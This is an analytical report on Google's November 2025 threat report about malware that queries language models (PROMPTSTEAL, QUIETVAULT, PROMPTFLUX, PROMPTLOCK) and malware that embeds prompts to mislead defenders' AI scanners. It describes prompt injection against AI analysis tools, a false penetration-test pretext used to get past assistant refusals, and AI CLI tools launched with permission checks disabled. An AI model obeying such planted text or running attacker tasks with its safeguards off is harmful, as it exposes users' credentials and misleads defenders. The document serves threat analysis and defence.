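# Malware That Queries Language Models While It Runs: The Five Programs in Google's November 2025 Threat Report

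## What did Google report, and which of the five programs query a language model?

Malware is software that damages a computer, spies on its user or gives an outsider control of the machine. On 5 November 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks hackers, published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a report on how attackers use artificial intelligence. The report lists five malicious programs with "novel AI capabilities": FRUITSHELL, PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTLOCK, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT. While running, all except FRUITSHELL query a large language model, an AI system that produces text or code in response to a written request called a prompt. GTIG says FRUITSHELL contains prompts but does not send them to a model.

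The five programs take up only part of the report, which has four main findings. Besides the malware, GTIG described attackers who posed as students or as players in hacking competitions to get around the safeguards of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. It also described a maturing underground market in AI tools for criminals, and state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China that used Gemini at every stage of their work. GTIG gives only PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL their own sections and covers each of the other three programs in a table row.

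The report updates Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025. That earlier report found that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries were using Gemini, mostly to do research, fix code, and write and translate content. They were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". Other firms reported similar findings. For example, Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point told TechTarget, for its article *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, that his team still saw no sophisticated or previously unseen malware resulting from AI use.

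The two reports may differ partly because GTIG looked at different evidence. For the January report, its analysts studied prompts that government-backed groups entered in the Gemini web application during 2024. Those data would not show a program on a victim's computer sending requests to another company's model. The November findings rest on what GTIG calls the broader threat landscape. However, GTIG dates its discovery of both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL to June 2025, so there was also new malware to find.

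### What changes when malware requests its instructions

Ordinary malware carries its instructions in its own code. Its author decides beforehand which folders it will search, which files it will copy and where it will send them. An antivirus company that obtains one copy can read those instructions and pick out a static signature, a fixed pattern its software uses to recognise other copies. Much malware also contacts a command-and-control server, the attacker's computer that sends orders and receives stolen data. Some orders can therefore arrive after the malware is written, but someone on the attacker's side has to supply them.

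A program that makes runtime queries replaces some of its commands with a prompt that describes a task in ordinary language. While running on the victim's machine, the program sends the prompt to a model, often through an API, an interface that lets one program use another's service. A secret string called an API key authorises the use. The model returns code or commands, and the program runs them. An analyst who opens the file therefore finds a description of the task but not the commands, which may differ from one run to the next. The attacker relies on a model that someone else may control and on output that nobody reads before it runs.

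Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that such programs can receive commands from AI models "rather than traditional command-and-control (C2) servers". This description is a little too broad, because PROMPTSTEAL gets its commands from a model but still sends the data it collects to a server that the attackers control.

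### Three uses of AI that press coverage ran together

Malware written with AI may run like any other malware, without querying a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) later gave two clear examples, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which it found in Russia-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), GTIG concluded that a model had generated large amounts of harmless filler code to hide what the two programs do. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 separate places, only to look unremarkable. CANFAIL still contains the model's comments, which identify the blocks of code that do nothing.

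Malware that queries a model at runtime differs from malware written with a model's help, because the model takes part in the attack itself. A third kind of malware carries text meant to mislead the AI that a defender uses to inspect suspicious files, and the attacker need not use a model at all. A single program could combine all three, but evidence that it does one of these things is not evidence that it does another.

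News reports that day mixed up malware that queries a language model with other AI-related malware. Geller (2025), in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, first reported that attackers had "recently begun using AI to develop malware", which concerns how malware is written, and then turned to malware that changes during an attack. The article's subheading describes at least five families that "use AI to reinvent themselves", but only PROMPTFLUX, of the five, has rewriting its own code as its main purpose. SecurityWeek's *Malware Now Uses AI During Execution to Mutate and Collect Data* included FRUITSHELL among programs that "use AI during an attack", and Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* counted it as "AI-powered malware". GTIG's table makes this confusion easy because it lists all five programs under one heading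 and has no column for whether a program queries a model. The table below adds that column.

| Program | Type | Queries a model? | Which model | GTIG's status | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Data miner (collects documents and system details) | Yes | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Observed in operations | APT28 |
| QUIETVAULT | Credential stealer (takes access tokens) | Yes, through AI tools already on the victim's machine | GTIG names none | Observed in operations | None from GTIG |
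| PROMPTFLUX | Dropper (installs other code) | Yes | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Experimental | None; file names suggest a profit motive |
| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware (encrypts files for ransom) | Yes | GTIG names none | Experimental | Researchers' proof of concept |
| FRUITSHELL | Reverse shell (gives remote control) | No | None | Observed in operations | None from GTIG |

GTIG does not define its two status labels. From the way it uses them, "observed in operations" means it saw the malware in real attacks, and "experimental" means it judged the program to be a test or a proof of concept (a program built to show that a technique works). Neither label indicates how many victims there were or how successful the malware was.

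GTIG attributes PROMPTSTEAL to APT28, a hacking group with ties to Russian military intelligence, without giving the level of confidence that analysts usually attach to such a judgement. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, had reported the same program in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG and attributed it to APT28 with moderate confidence, according to Cybersecurity Help's *APT28 targets Ukrainian defense sector using AI-powered Lamehug malware*. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attack methods, treats the two names as referring to one program.

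### FRUITSHELL and text that targets the defender's AI

A shell is the part of an operating system that accepts typed commands. In a reverse shell, the victim's computer opens a connection to the attacker's server, and the attacker sends commands back over it. This helps the attacker because firewalls tend to be stricter about incoming connections than outgoing ones. Attackers used reverse shells long before language models existed. FRUITSHELL is a publicly available reverse shell written in PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows.

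The program is on the list only because its code includes fixed prompts, which GTIG reports are meant to get it past security tools that rely on a language model. Some defenders now have a language model judge what the code in a suspicious file does. The model receives the defender's instructions and the attacker's file as one body of text, with no dependable boundary between them, so it can treat words in the file as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

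GTIG does not reproduce the prompts, name a product they bypassed, or identify any of FRUITSHELL's users or victims. No independent analysis of the program seems to be public either. The security company PolySwarm includes it in a survey of AI-enabled malware, but only restates GTIG's description in a sentence. So it is unknown whether the prompts have ever worked. The label "observed in operations" does not show that they have, because an attacker may well have picked FRUITSHELL as a free reverse shell and cared little about the extra text.

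In June 2025, five months before Google's report, Check Point Research had already described a malware sample containing text aimed at AI analysis tools. By the middle of 2026 the technique had become fairly common, and a group that works in Russia's interest had adopted it. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026), published by The Hacker News on 1 September, reported the discovery by the Slovak security firm ESET. The group, UAC-0099, which has a record of attacks on transport and energy companies, had attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon.

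The request sits in a comment, which the computer skips, so it doesn't affect how the script runs. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that fetches further malware and that only UAC-0099 uses. ESET, which named the technique GuardBreaker, believes the group wanted to trigger an AI scanner's safety rules so that the model would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious lines. In other recent attacks, UAC-0099's malware checked for analysis tools such as IDA and Wireshark, and ESET sees the comment as an extension of that practice to AI. ESET does not report that any scanner stopped. The group may matter more than the technique. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, UAC-0099 breaks into networks and passes confirmed targets to Sandworm, a hacking unit with links to Russian military intelligence.

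Criminals used the weapons version before UAC-0099 did. In June 2026, security companies found text about biological and nuclear weapons in poisoned Python packages, bundles of reusable code that developers download from public collections. GTIG covered the method in a September 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. GTIG attributed the text to UNC6780, a criminal group also known as TeamPCP, according to CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it*. The Hacker News is less sure who was behind the June packages, because the source code of the worm involved had leaked in May and others could copy it.

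Other attackers have tried different ways to evade analysis by language models. ESET mentions one prompt that told any analysing model to report the package as clean, and a file that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text the model can take in. ESET mainly advises that no single model should be able to clear a file, and that a scanner's failure to return an answer should trigger further checks. For a defender who follows this advice, the nuclear-weapon comment becomes a reason for suspicion. None of this is evidence about whether querying a model helps malware, so FRUITSHELL can be left out of that question.

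### GTIG's claims beside its own table

In its report's summary, GTIG writes that attackers are "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", with tools that "dynamically alter behavior mid-execution". However, two of the five programs, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, are labelled "experimental". GTIG observed the other three in operations. Of these, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT query a model, but FRUITSHELL does not. GTIG names a group and a target country only for PROMPTSTEAL. PROMPTFLUX best fits the phrase about altering behaviour, but GTIG judged that it was still in development or testing and could not yet compromise a victim's device.

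Two programs are enough to make the opening statement true, but they are weak support for the "new operational phase of AI abuse" that GTIG announces in the next sentence. GTIG is more careful further down, where it calls the technique "still nascent" and says it is "only now starting to see this type of activity". It also says four times that hackers and propagandists are using Gemini itself much as they were in January, for productivity and without novel capabilities.

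Google's other publications that day used milder language, though not consistently. The short companion post from Google (2025) says attackers are "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations", while the report says they are deploying malware. Joyce wrote that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" it, then in the next sentence described a shift "from experimentation to wider takeup of tools". "Experimenting" fits the table better than "deploying". In its February 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally change the threat.

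The claims to be first need the same care. GTIG makes three of them in the November report, and all three concern its own observations:

- It had for the first time identified malware families that use language models during execution, with PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL as examples.
- In 2025 it had for the first time discovered a code family that used AI in mid-run to change the malware's behaviour. GTIG does not name the family in that sentence; PROMPTFLUX is the likeliest candidate.
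- APT28's use of PROMPTSTEAL was its "first observation of malware querying an LLM deployed in live operations".

The heading over the first of these, "First Use of 'Just-in-Time' AI in Malware", omits the qualification, so it describes the first use ever rather than the first GTIG had seen. MITRE ATT&CK likewise calls LAMEHUG the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack by querying language models. If MalTerminal, which also queries a model, proves to be older, the heading would be wrong, but GTIG's claim about APT28 and live operations would still stand.

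## How did PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT work, and who used them?

PROMPTSTEAL, the program behind GTIG's claim about live operations, first became public as LAMEHUG. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian response team, described it in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), an alert issued on 17 July, almost four months before Google's report. Security companies then analyzed samples, and their findings show how an infection proceeds from the first email to the theft of documents.

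### A PROMPTSTEAL infection, step by step

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA learned that emails supposedly from a ministry official were circulating among Ukrainian government bodies. The attackers sent them from a compromised email account. Each email had a ZIP archive attached, named to look like a PDF appendix. The archive held a file ending in .pif, an old Windows file type that runs as a program when opened. The attackers had written the program in Python and packaged it with PyInstaller, which lets Python scripts run on computers without Python installed.

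Anyone who opened the file saw a decoy PDF with content aimed at a government body. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, an analysis of several samples, describes how the program unpacks the PDF from its own code and displays it. Meanwhile, a separate thread contacts a language model.

PROMPTSTEAL queries Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model that the Chinese company Alibaba built and released for anyone to run. It reaches the model through the API of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The prompts are fixed text inside the program. The .pif version stores them in Base64, an encoding that hides text from a casual reader but anyone can reverse.

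PROMPTSTEAL requests two sets of Windows commands from a language model. The first is to create a folder and save a description of the computer there, including its hardware, running processes, network connections and Windows domain. The second is to copy Office, PDF and text files from the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders into the same folder. Both prompts tell the model to return only commands, because the program passes the reply straight to Windows. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it executes the reply "blindly", without checking what the commands do.

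Splunk intercepted the model's replies and found commands that used standard Windows tools, such as systeminfo and whoami to describe the computer and its user, and xcopy to gather the documents. Splunk also writes that the commands run with administrator-level privileges, but this is probably a misunderstanding. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* notes that the prompts give the model the role of a Windows system administrator. That role doesn't give the program any extra rights on the computer.

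Finally, PROMPTSTEAL sends out what it has collected. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, found two methods. The .pif version uploads the files to a page on a hijacked website. Another version uses SFTP, a file-transfer protocol, to reach a server whose address and password are in the code. PROMPTSTEAL never sends the results back to the model. Every infected computer sends the same prompts, so the model cannot tailor its commands to the victim.

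### Fake image generators and leaked API keys

CERT-UA found at least two more variants, with file names that refer to AI image generation. The fake image generator does make pictures, by sending the user's request to an image model on Hugging Face while the theft runs in the background.

It is unclear how this version reached anyone. Splunk says CERT-UA reported that attackers emailed it to victims, and MITRE ATT&CK also lists email attachments posing as AI applications. However, the only email attachment in CERT-UA's alert is the archive with the .pif file.

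PROMPTSTEAL needs an API key to use Hugging Face, and Simonovich counted about 270 in the malware. SentinelLABS found 284 different keys across 17 samples and traced them to a dump of leaked credentials seen in 2023. This supports GTIG's judgement that the keys were probably stolen, though the attackers may have taken them from the old leak rather than stealing them themselves. Having many keys lets the malware keep working after Hugging Face cancels some of them, but defenders can search for the keys embedded in its files.

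By November, GTIG had seen newer samples that used obfuscation (code deliberately made hard to read) and communicated with the attackers' server in a different way. GTIG gives no details, but the changes show that someone kept working on the program after GTIG first found it.

### How firm is the link to APT28?

CERT-UA did not explain its moderate confidence that APT28 was behind the July emails. Its parent agency, SSSCIP, repeated the judgement with the same confidence on 28 July in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), also without giving grounds. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya noted at the time, in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), that CERT-UA had provided no rationale.

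GTIG states no level of confidence, but it dates its own finding to June, weeks before CERT-UA heard about the emails. GTIG was therefore probably not just repeating CERT-UA's finding, and it may have had evidence that CERT-UA lacked. GTIG has published no such evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two bodies reached their judgements independently or shared what they knew.

Later publications add little evidence for the attribution to APT28. Simonovich cites CERT-UA for it and ties APT28 to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence. MITRE ATT&CK lists APT28 as the program's user based on earlier reports. The attribution may well be right, but it depends on statements from two organisations, and the first to publish was only moderately confident.

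### A trial on real targets

Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, believes that APT28 was testing the technique. He gives five reasons:

- The code is simple by APT28's standards.
- The program does little to hide its use of an AI service.
- Its prompts are easy to recognise.
- Russia has a history of testing cyber weapons in Ukraine.
- The versions send out data in different ways, which suggests experimentation.

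Some of these reasons are weak. Simple code and poor concealment would also fit a less skilled group, so they are as much a reason to doubt the attribution as to suspect a trial. The point about Ukraine assumes that the attackers were Russian. The differences between versions are stronger evidence of a trial, and the further changes that GTIG saw add to it.

Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at MITRE, which runs the ATT&CK catalogue, also saw the campaign as a pilot or test. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, Russo calls it "fairly primitive" and says there was no "intelligent control" because people had scripted the whole sequence and the model handled only low-level tasks. Russo's team had built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory.

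The trial was also a real attack that reached government inboxes, but almost nothing is public about any harm it caused. CERT-UA says the email went to executive authorities and the target was the security and defence sector. It does not say how many people received the email, how many opened the attachment, or whether the attackers obtained any documents. GTIG gives no figures either.

PROMPTSTEAL could not have stolen any documents without the model, which supplies the commands that copy them. But because the prompts never change, the attackers could have queried the model once on their own computer, tested the answer and put the commands in the program. Wiz, a cloud security company, makes this argument about both PROMPTSTEAL and the Nx attack, in which QUIETVAULT appeared, in *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*. Wiz thinks the attackers would have done better without AI and may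 have used it for the novelty.

### QUIETVAULT and the poisoned Nx packages

QUIETVAULT steals credentials with ordinary code and uses AI only to look for more. GTIG's November report does not say where the program came from. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) later identified it as the malicious code in the August 2025 "s1ngularity" attack on users of Nx, a tool for building and testing software. Developers download Nx from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, reports that Nx has about 6 million installs a week.

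The attackers first exploited a flaw in Nx's automation. On 21 August the Nx team added a script that ran on GitHub, where Nx keeps its code, whenever someone proposed a change. The script put the proposal's title into a command without filtering it, so anyone could run their own commands by writing them in a title. The team removed the script the next day, after someone pointed out the flaw on X, but old copies of the code still contained the script.

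According to the Nx team's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), an attacker stole the token that authorises new npm releases on 24 August. The team believes the attacker did this by exploiting one of those old copies. On the evening of 26 August, US Eastern time, the attacker used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx and several related packages. npm removed most of them about four hours after the first appeared.

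Installing a malicious version of Nx was enough to run QUIETVAULT. Some victims did not choose to install Nx, but their code editor had an extension called Nx Console, which downloaded the latest version of Nx to check its version number. For them, opening the editor while a malicious version was the latest started the malware.

QUIETVAULT's ordinary code stole GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords and keys. The program then looked for three AI command-line tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, which can search files and run commands for their user. It started whichever tool it found with the permission checks switched off, and prompted the tool to write down the locations of files that might be of interest, such as cryptocurrency wallets or configuration files.

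QUIETVAULT published what it collected in a new public repository, or project folder, on the victim's GitHub account. Anyone who found it could download and decode the contents. The malware also added a shutdown command to files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Unlike PROMPTSTEAL, it needed no API keys of its own, because it used AI tools already set up on the victim's machine.

### What the Nx attack exposed

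The security companies Wiz and GitGuardian analysed the leaked data first-hand in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025), respectively. Their figures cover the original theft and the events of 28 August, when attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

| What was exposed | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Original theft: extent | Over 1,700 users | About 1,400 repositories, 1,079 with secrets in them |
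| Original theft: distinct secrets | Over 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Private repositories made public | Over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Secrets in those repositories | Thousands of valid credentials | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |

The companies worked from different data, and their totals are approximate. In its summary, for example, GitGuardian counts each of its 1,079 repositories as a different developer's system, but Wiz found that some users had more than one repository because the malware had run several times.

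Slow clean-up made the damage worse. GitHub took down the repositories with the stolen data, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. GitHub did not cancel most of them until 29 or 30 August. On 31 August attackers used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 more repositories, all belonging to one organisation.

### How often the AI step worked

Both companies also measured the results of QUIETVAULT's use of AI. About half of the victims in Wiz's sample had at least one of the three tools, most often Claude. Some tools could not run properly because the account had no credit or the login failed. Claude refused almost a quarter of requests. Gemini refused less often, but in almost a quarter of its runs its default settings stopped it from searching outside the current workspace. In many other cases the tools searched only Nx's own folder and found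 14 or 15 harmless files.

The attackers changed the prompt as they released new versions that evening. An early prompt focused on cryptocurrency wallets. In another, they claimed that the search was part of an authorised penetration test, a simulated attack that an organisation commissions to check its security. Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. They later dropped the claim and described a plain file search.

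The AI step took data in under a quarter of Wiz's cases. It yielded more than 20,000 files from 225 users, but the files contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency.

GitGuardian found AI tools on a smaller share of the infected systems, 33%. QUIETVAULT tried to use them on 366 systems and got the list of files on only 95, or 26%. Wiz's percentage is similar, but it seems to be a share of all the victims in its sample, while GitGuardian counts only those with an AI tool. On GitGuardian's figures, the AI step produced a list on about 9% of all infected systems.

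Going by Wiz's numbers, AI probably accounted for less than 5% of the stolen secrets (fewer than 100 of more than 2,000). Its share of the harm could be larger, since a single cloud key can be very valuable, but neither company describes a later break-in that began with a secret the AI step had found. The mass exposure of private repositories depended on GitHub tokens, which QUIETVAULT's ordinary code collected, so the attack would have done almost as much damage without the AI step.

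### UNC6426: from one stolen token to a company's cloud

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a break-in at an unnamed company and gave the most detailed account of what a stolen token led to. Google calls the intruder UNC6426, a label for activity it has not tied to a known group.

An employee at the company opened a code editor that had the Nx Console extension. QUIETVAULT ran, stole the employee's GitHub token and uploaded it to a public repository. Someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub account later that day. Two days after the infection, UNC6426 searched the account with NORDSTREAM, a tool that extracts secrets from the systems developers use to test and release software. UNC6426 obtained the credentials of a service account, an account meant for programs.

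The company had set up its Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud to trust its GitHub account so that new software could go live automatically. UNC6426 used the service account to obtain temporary AWS credentials through this connection. Their role had far more permissions than it needed, including permission to create other roles. UNC6426 created one with full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the token was stolen.

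The intruder then copied files from the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and made all of the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company detected the activity three days after the infection and removed the intruder's access.

Google treats UNC6426 as separate from the group behind the Nx attack, which it calls an "unknown threat group". The distinction is not entirely clear in its report. The text attributes the first use of the stolen token to the unknown group, but the diagram shows UNC6426 entering GitHub with the stolen keys. UNC6426 also renamed the company's repositories in the same style that Wiz and GitGuardian saw in the mass exposure of 28 August. This could point to a connection, or UNC6426 could have copied the style. Having the token does not show a connection, because anyone could have taken it from a public repository.

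Google's text and diagram also differ on what AI contributed. The diagram shows QUIETVAULT obtaining the keys with AI that helped identify files of interest. In the text, Google says only that the malware used an AI tool on the employee's computer to "attempt" a search, and does not report that the search found anything. The text fits better with Wiz's analysis, in which QUIETVAULT extracts GitHub tokens directly. QUIETVAULT therefore almost certainly did not need AI to steal the token that gave access to the company's cloud, and Google does not describe UNC6426 using AI afterwards.

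## Why were PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK classed as experimental?

GTIG classed both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK as experimental, but they are experimental in different senses. PROMPTFLUX looks like a criminal's unfinished tool. PROMPTLOCK is a research prototype that researchers at New York University (NYU) built and tested in a laboratory. No victim of either program is publicly known.

### PROMPTFLUX, a dropper meant to rewrite itself

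Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. The program is written in VBScript, a scripting language that has long come with Windows. Opening it starts an installer, which GTIG says is a decoy to hide the program's other activity. PROMPTFLUX tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, and it contacts Gemini.

A PROMPTFLUX component named "Thinking Robot" periodically sends Gemini a prompt that requests VBScript code for evading antivirus software and tells the model to return only code. The API key is in the program. The author chose Gemini 1.5 Flash under a name ending in "-latest", which always points to the newest stable release, so that the program would keep working when Google retired an older one. PROMPTFLUX saves the model's replies in a log file.

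GTIG thinks the aim was to defeat static signatures. One variant replaces Thinking Robot with a function called "Thinging", whose prompt asks Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour. Each new version has to keep the decoy, the API key and the rewriting instructions so that it can produce the next one.

GTIG judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing because of two features of its code. First, some incomplete features were "commented out", or marked so that the computer skips them. One of these was the function that lets the program update itself. Samples with this function disabled could request new code and log it, but could not use it to update themselves. Second, the program limits its own calls to Gemini. This is weaker evidence, because a finished program might also limit its calls to save money or attract less attention.

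GTIG's description of PROMPTFLUX also fits its judgement that the program could not yet compromise a device, because GTIG mentions nothing for the dropper to install except the decoy.

GTIG's table gives a different impression, because its PROMPTFLUX row does not mention that the self-update function was switched off. The row describes regeneration as the program's "primary capability", which it "achieves" through Gemini, and says the program saves each new version in the Startup folder, from which Windows runs programs when a user logs in. Help Net Security likewise wrote that PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini to rewrite its code every hour, although it did include the "experimental" label. The hourly variant may have worked, since GTIG does not say whether its rewriting function was active. But GTIG describes only the instructions in the variant's prompt, and reports no rewritten copy. Each rewrite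 would have to be a working program that could produce the next one, so a single serious mistake by the model could stop the process.

GTIG has not tied PROMPTFLUX to any group. It suspects a financial motive because the file names, such as "crypted_ScreenRec_webinstall", seem designed to attract users in any country or industry. Spies usually choose their targets more narrowly. The names are still weak evidence, since they suggest how the author hoped to spread the program but not that anyone received it.

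Google had an unusual advantage because the malware depended on Google's own service. It disabled the "assets" connected with the activity but did not list them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then used the findings to strengthen the Gemini model and its classifiers, separate systems that detect harmful requests. GTIG says this enables Gemini to refuse to help with such attacks in future, but it gives no test results, and it repeats nearly the same sentence after most of the report's other cases of misuse. It also does not date these measures, so it is unclear whether they were in place by September 2025, when GTIG identified HONESTCUE, another program that gets code from Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

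### How ESET found PROMPTLOCK

Anton Cherepanov, a malware researcher at ESET, checks new uploads to VirusTotal every day for previously undescribed threats. In late August 2025 he found ransomware that sent prompts to a language model and ran the code it got back. The Hacker News (2025) reports that someone in the United States uploaded the files on 25 August. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* says Cherepanov found them that day, but Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) says he found them on the morning of 26 August and ESET first announced the discovery later that day. The time difference between the United States and Slovakia might explain the conflicting dates.

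ESET named the program PromptLock and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. In a press release on 27 August, ESET (2025) said it considered PROMPTLOCK a proof of concept, though it also called the threat "very real". Cherepanov told CyberScoop that ESET's data from customers' computers showed no sign of attackers using it. The function for destroying data seemed unfinished, and the Bitcoin address for ransom payments was linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous creator, so a criminal who wanted to be paid would be unlikely to use it.

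On 28 August NYU announced a study showing that language models could carry out complete ransomware attacks, according to NYU's *Cybersecurity News and Insights*. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's engineering school, says that ESET learned of the program's origin two days after its own announcement. On 3 September ESET (2025) added a note to its blog post saying that the study's researchers had contacted it and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples. ESET said this supported its belief that PROMPTLOCK was a proof of concept, and it stood by its claim to have found the first known AI-powered ransomware.

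### Are PROMPTLOCK and the NYU prototype the same program?

The NYU team has said directly that PromptLock is its prototype, which goes further than "closely resembles." Md Raz, a doctoral student and the study's lead author, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* that the team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET found it there without knowing where it came from. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* also uses the two names for one program.

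The technical details also match. Both ESET's samples and the prototype are written in Go, request Lua scripts, use the same OpenAI model and encrypt files with the same unusual cipher, SPECK. The study's example ransom note also has a Bitcoin address linked to Nakamoto. But the function for destroying data worked in the study and looked unfinished in ESET's samples. The samples may have been an earlier build, which would also explain ESET's careful wording. The evidence leaves little doubt that the files came from NYU.

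Neither Raz nor the paper explains why the team uploaded them, but it was probably to check which antivirus products would detect the prototype. VirusTotal shows which products detect a file, and Raz told CyberScoop that none of the major ones detected the prototype.

Raz also said that the prototype had proved "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that ESET had taken it for working ransomware made by criminals, which overstates ESET's mistake. ESET did not know who had made the program and thought it might be a criminal's work in progress, but it never reported an attack. In an interview published by ESET, Cherepanov said that the current version "does not pose a serious threat". Still, ESET's headline about the first AI-powered ransomware spread more widely than its caveats, and CyberScoop's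 first report described the program as "in the wild".

### How the prototype divides up an attack

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains prompts and a small Lua interpreter, but little ready-made attack code. The program sends the prompts to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model runs on a server the attacker controls, because the team expected commercial providers to block such requests and suspend the account. Lua suited the project because the same script can run on Windows, Linux and small industrial computers.

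The attack has four stages:

1. In reconnaissance, the model writes scripts that describe the computer and list the files in the user's home folder.
2. In the "leverage" stage, it picks out the files that look sensitive and writes a script to read them.
3. In the launch stage, it chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files, and writes the code to do it.
4. In the notification stage, it writes a ransom note that refers to what it has found.

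After each script runs, PROMPTLOCK sends the log back to the model, which checks whether the script worked and suggests corrections if it did not. This feedback is the main difference from PROMPTSTEAL. PROMPTLOCK's prompts are fixed too, but the program adds information about the victim's computer to them, so the model can tailor its output to that computer.

The team made each task look like a legitimate request and never showed the model the whole attack. It did not use jailbreaks, special wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The prompt for encryption included an outline of the cipher, and if a script for stealing files failed, the program could use its own ordinary upload code. Raz and colleagues' statement that the model produces all malicious code during the attack is therefore not quite true of theft.

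### What the experiments found

Raz and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, on a Windows personal computer and a Linux company server, both virtual machines, and on a Raspberry Pi that stood in for an industrial controller. For each environment, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files and hid ten sensitive files in every set.

| Measure | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
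|---|---|---|
| Files found in the home folder | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitive files identified: personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Sensitive files identified: company server | 72% | 78% |
| Sensitive files identified: industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
| Runs in which theft succeeded (personal computer) | 50% | 70% |
| Runs in which encryption succeeded (company server) | 80% | 90% |
| Runs in which destruction succeeded (industrial controller) | 90% | 100% |
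| Chosen files successfully stolen, encrypted or destroyed | 90% | 96% |

The models were good at writing simple scripts and less good at judging which files mattered. They did worst on the industrial controller, where many important files were technical settings rather than private records. Even the better results may overstate their ability, since some planted files had names like "Family_SSN_List.csv" that revealed their contents. Both models chose the attack the team considered right for the type of machine in all runs except one, in which the smaller model chose theft as well as encryption for the server.

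Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text counts a run as successful at identifying files only if the model finds all ten. Yet the results show the larger model succeeding in every run on the industrial controller while finding fewer than half of the sensitive files, so the team must have applied a looser standard. The text also gives a 65% success rate for theft, though the two models' results on the personal computer average 60%. iTnews reported that the models "correctly flagged 63 to 96 percent of sensitive files", but that range combines two different measures. The lower figure is the smaller model's average for identifying sensitive files, and the upper one is the larger model's rate for attacking files it had already chosen.

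Runs counted as successful did not always produce usable encryption. The larger model implemented the cipher correctly every time, but the smaller one did so in only one of its eight successful runs. An attacker could adjust the decryption tool to handle most of the errors, but the team warns that such errors could occasionally leave files weakly protected or impossible to recover. If criminals cannot restore files, victims lose their main reason to pay. These errors are relevant to the samples that ESET found, which used the smaller model.

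The larger model had a different weakness in that it refused 68% to 86% of requests to read the contents of sensitive files, depending on the environment, while the smaller model refused nothing. The attack could continue after these refusals, but the ransom note then lacked personal details. The larger model also refused some requests to destroy files or write the note, but complied after the program automatically resent them.

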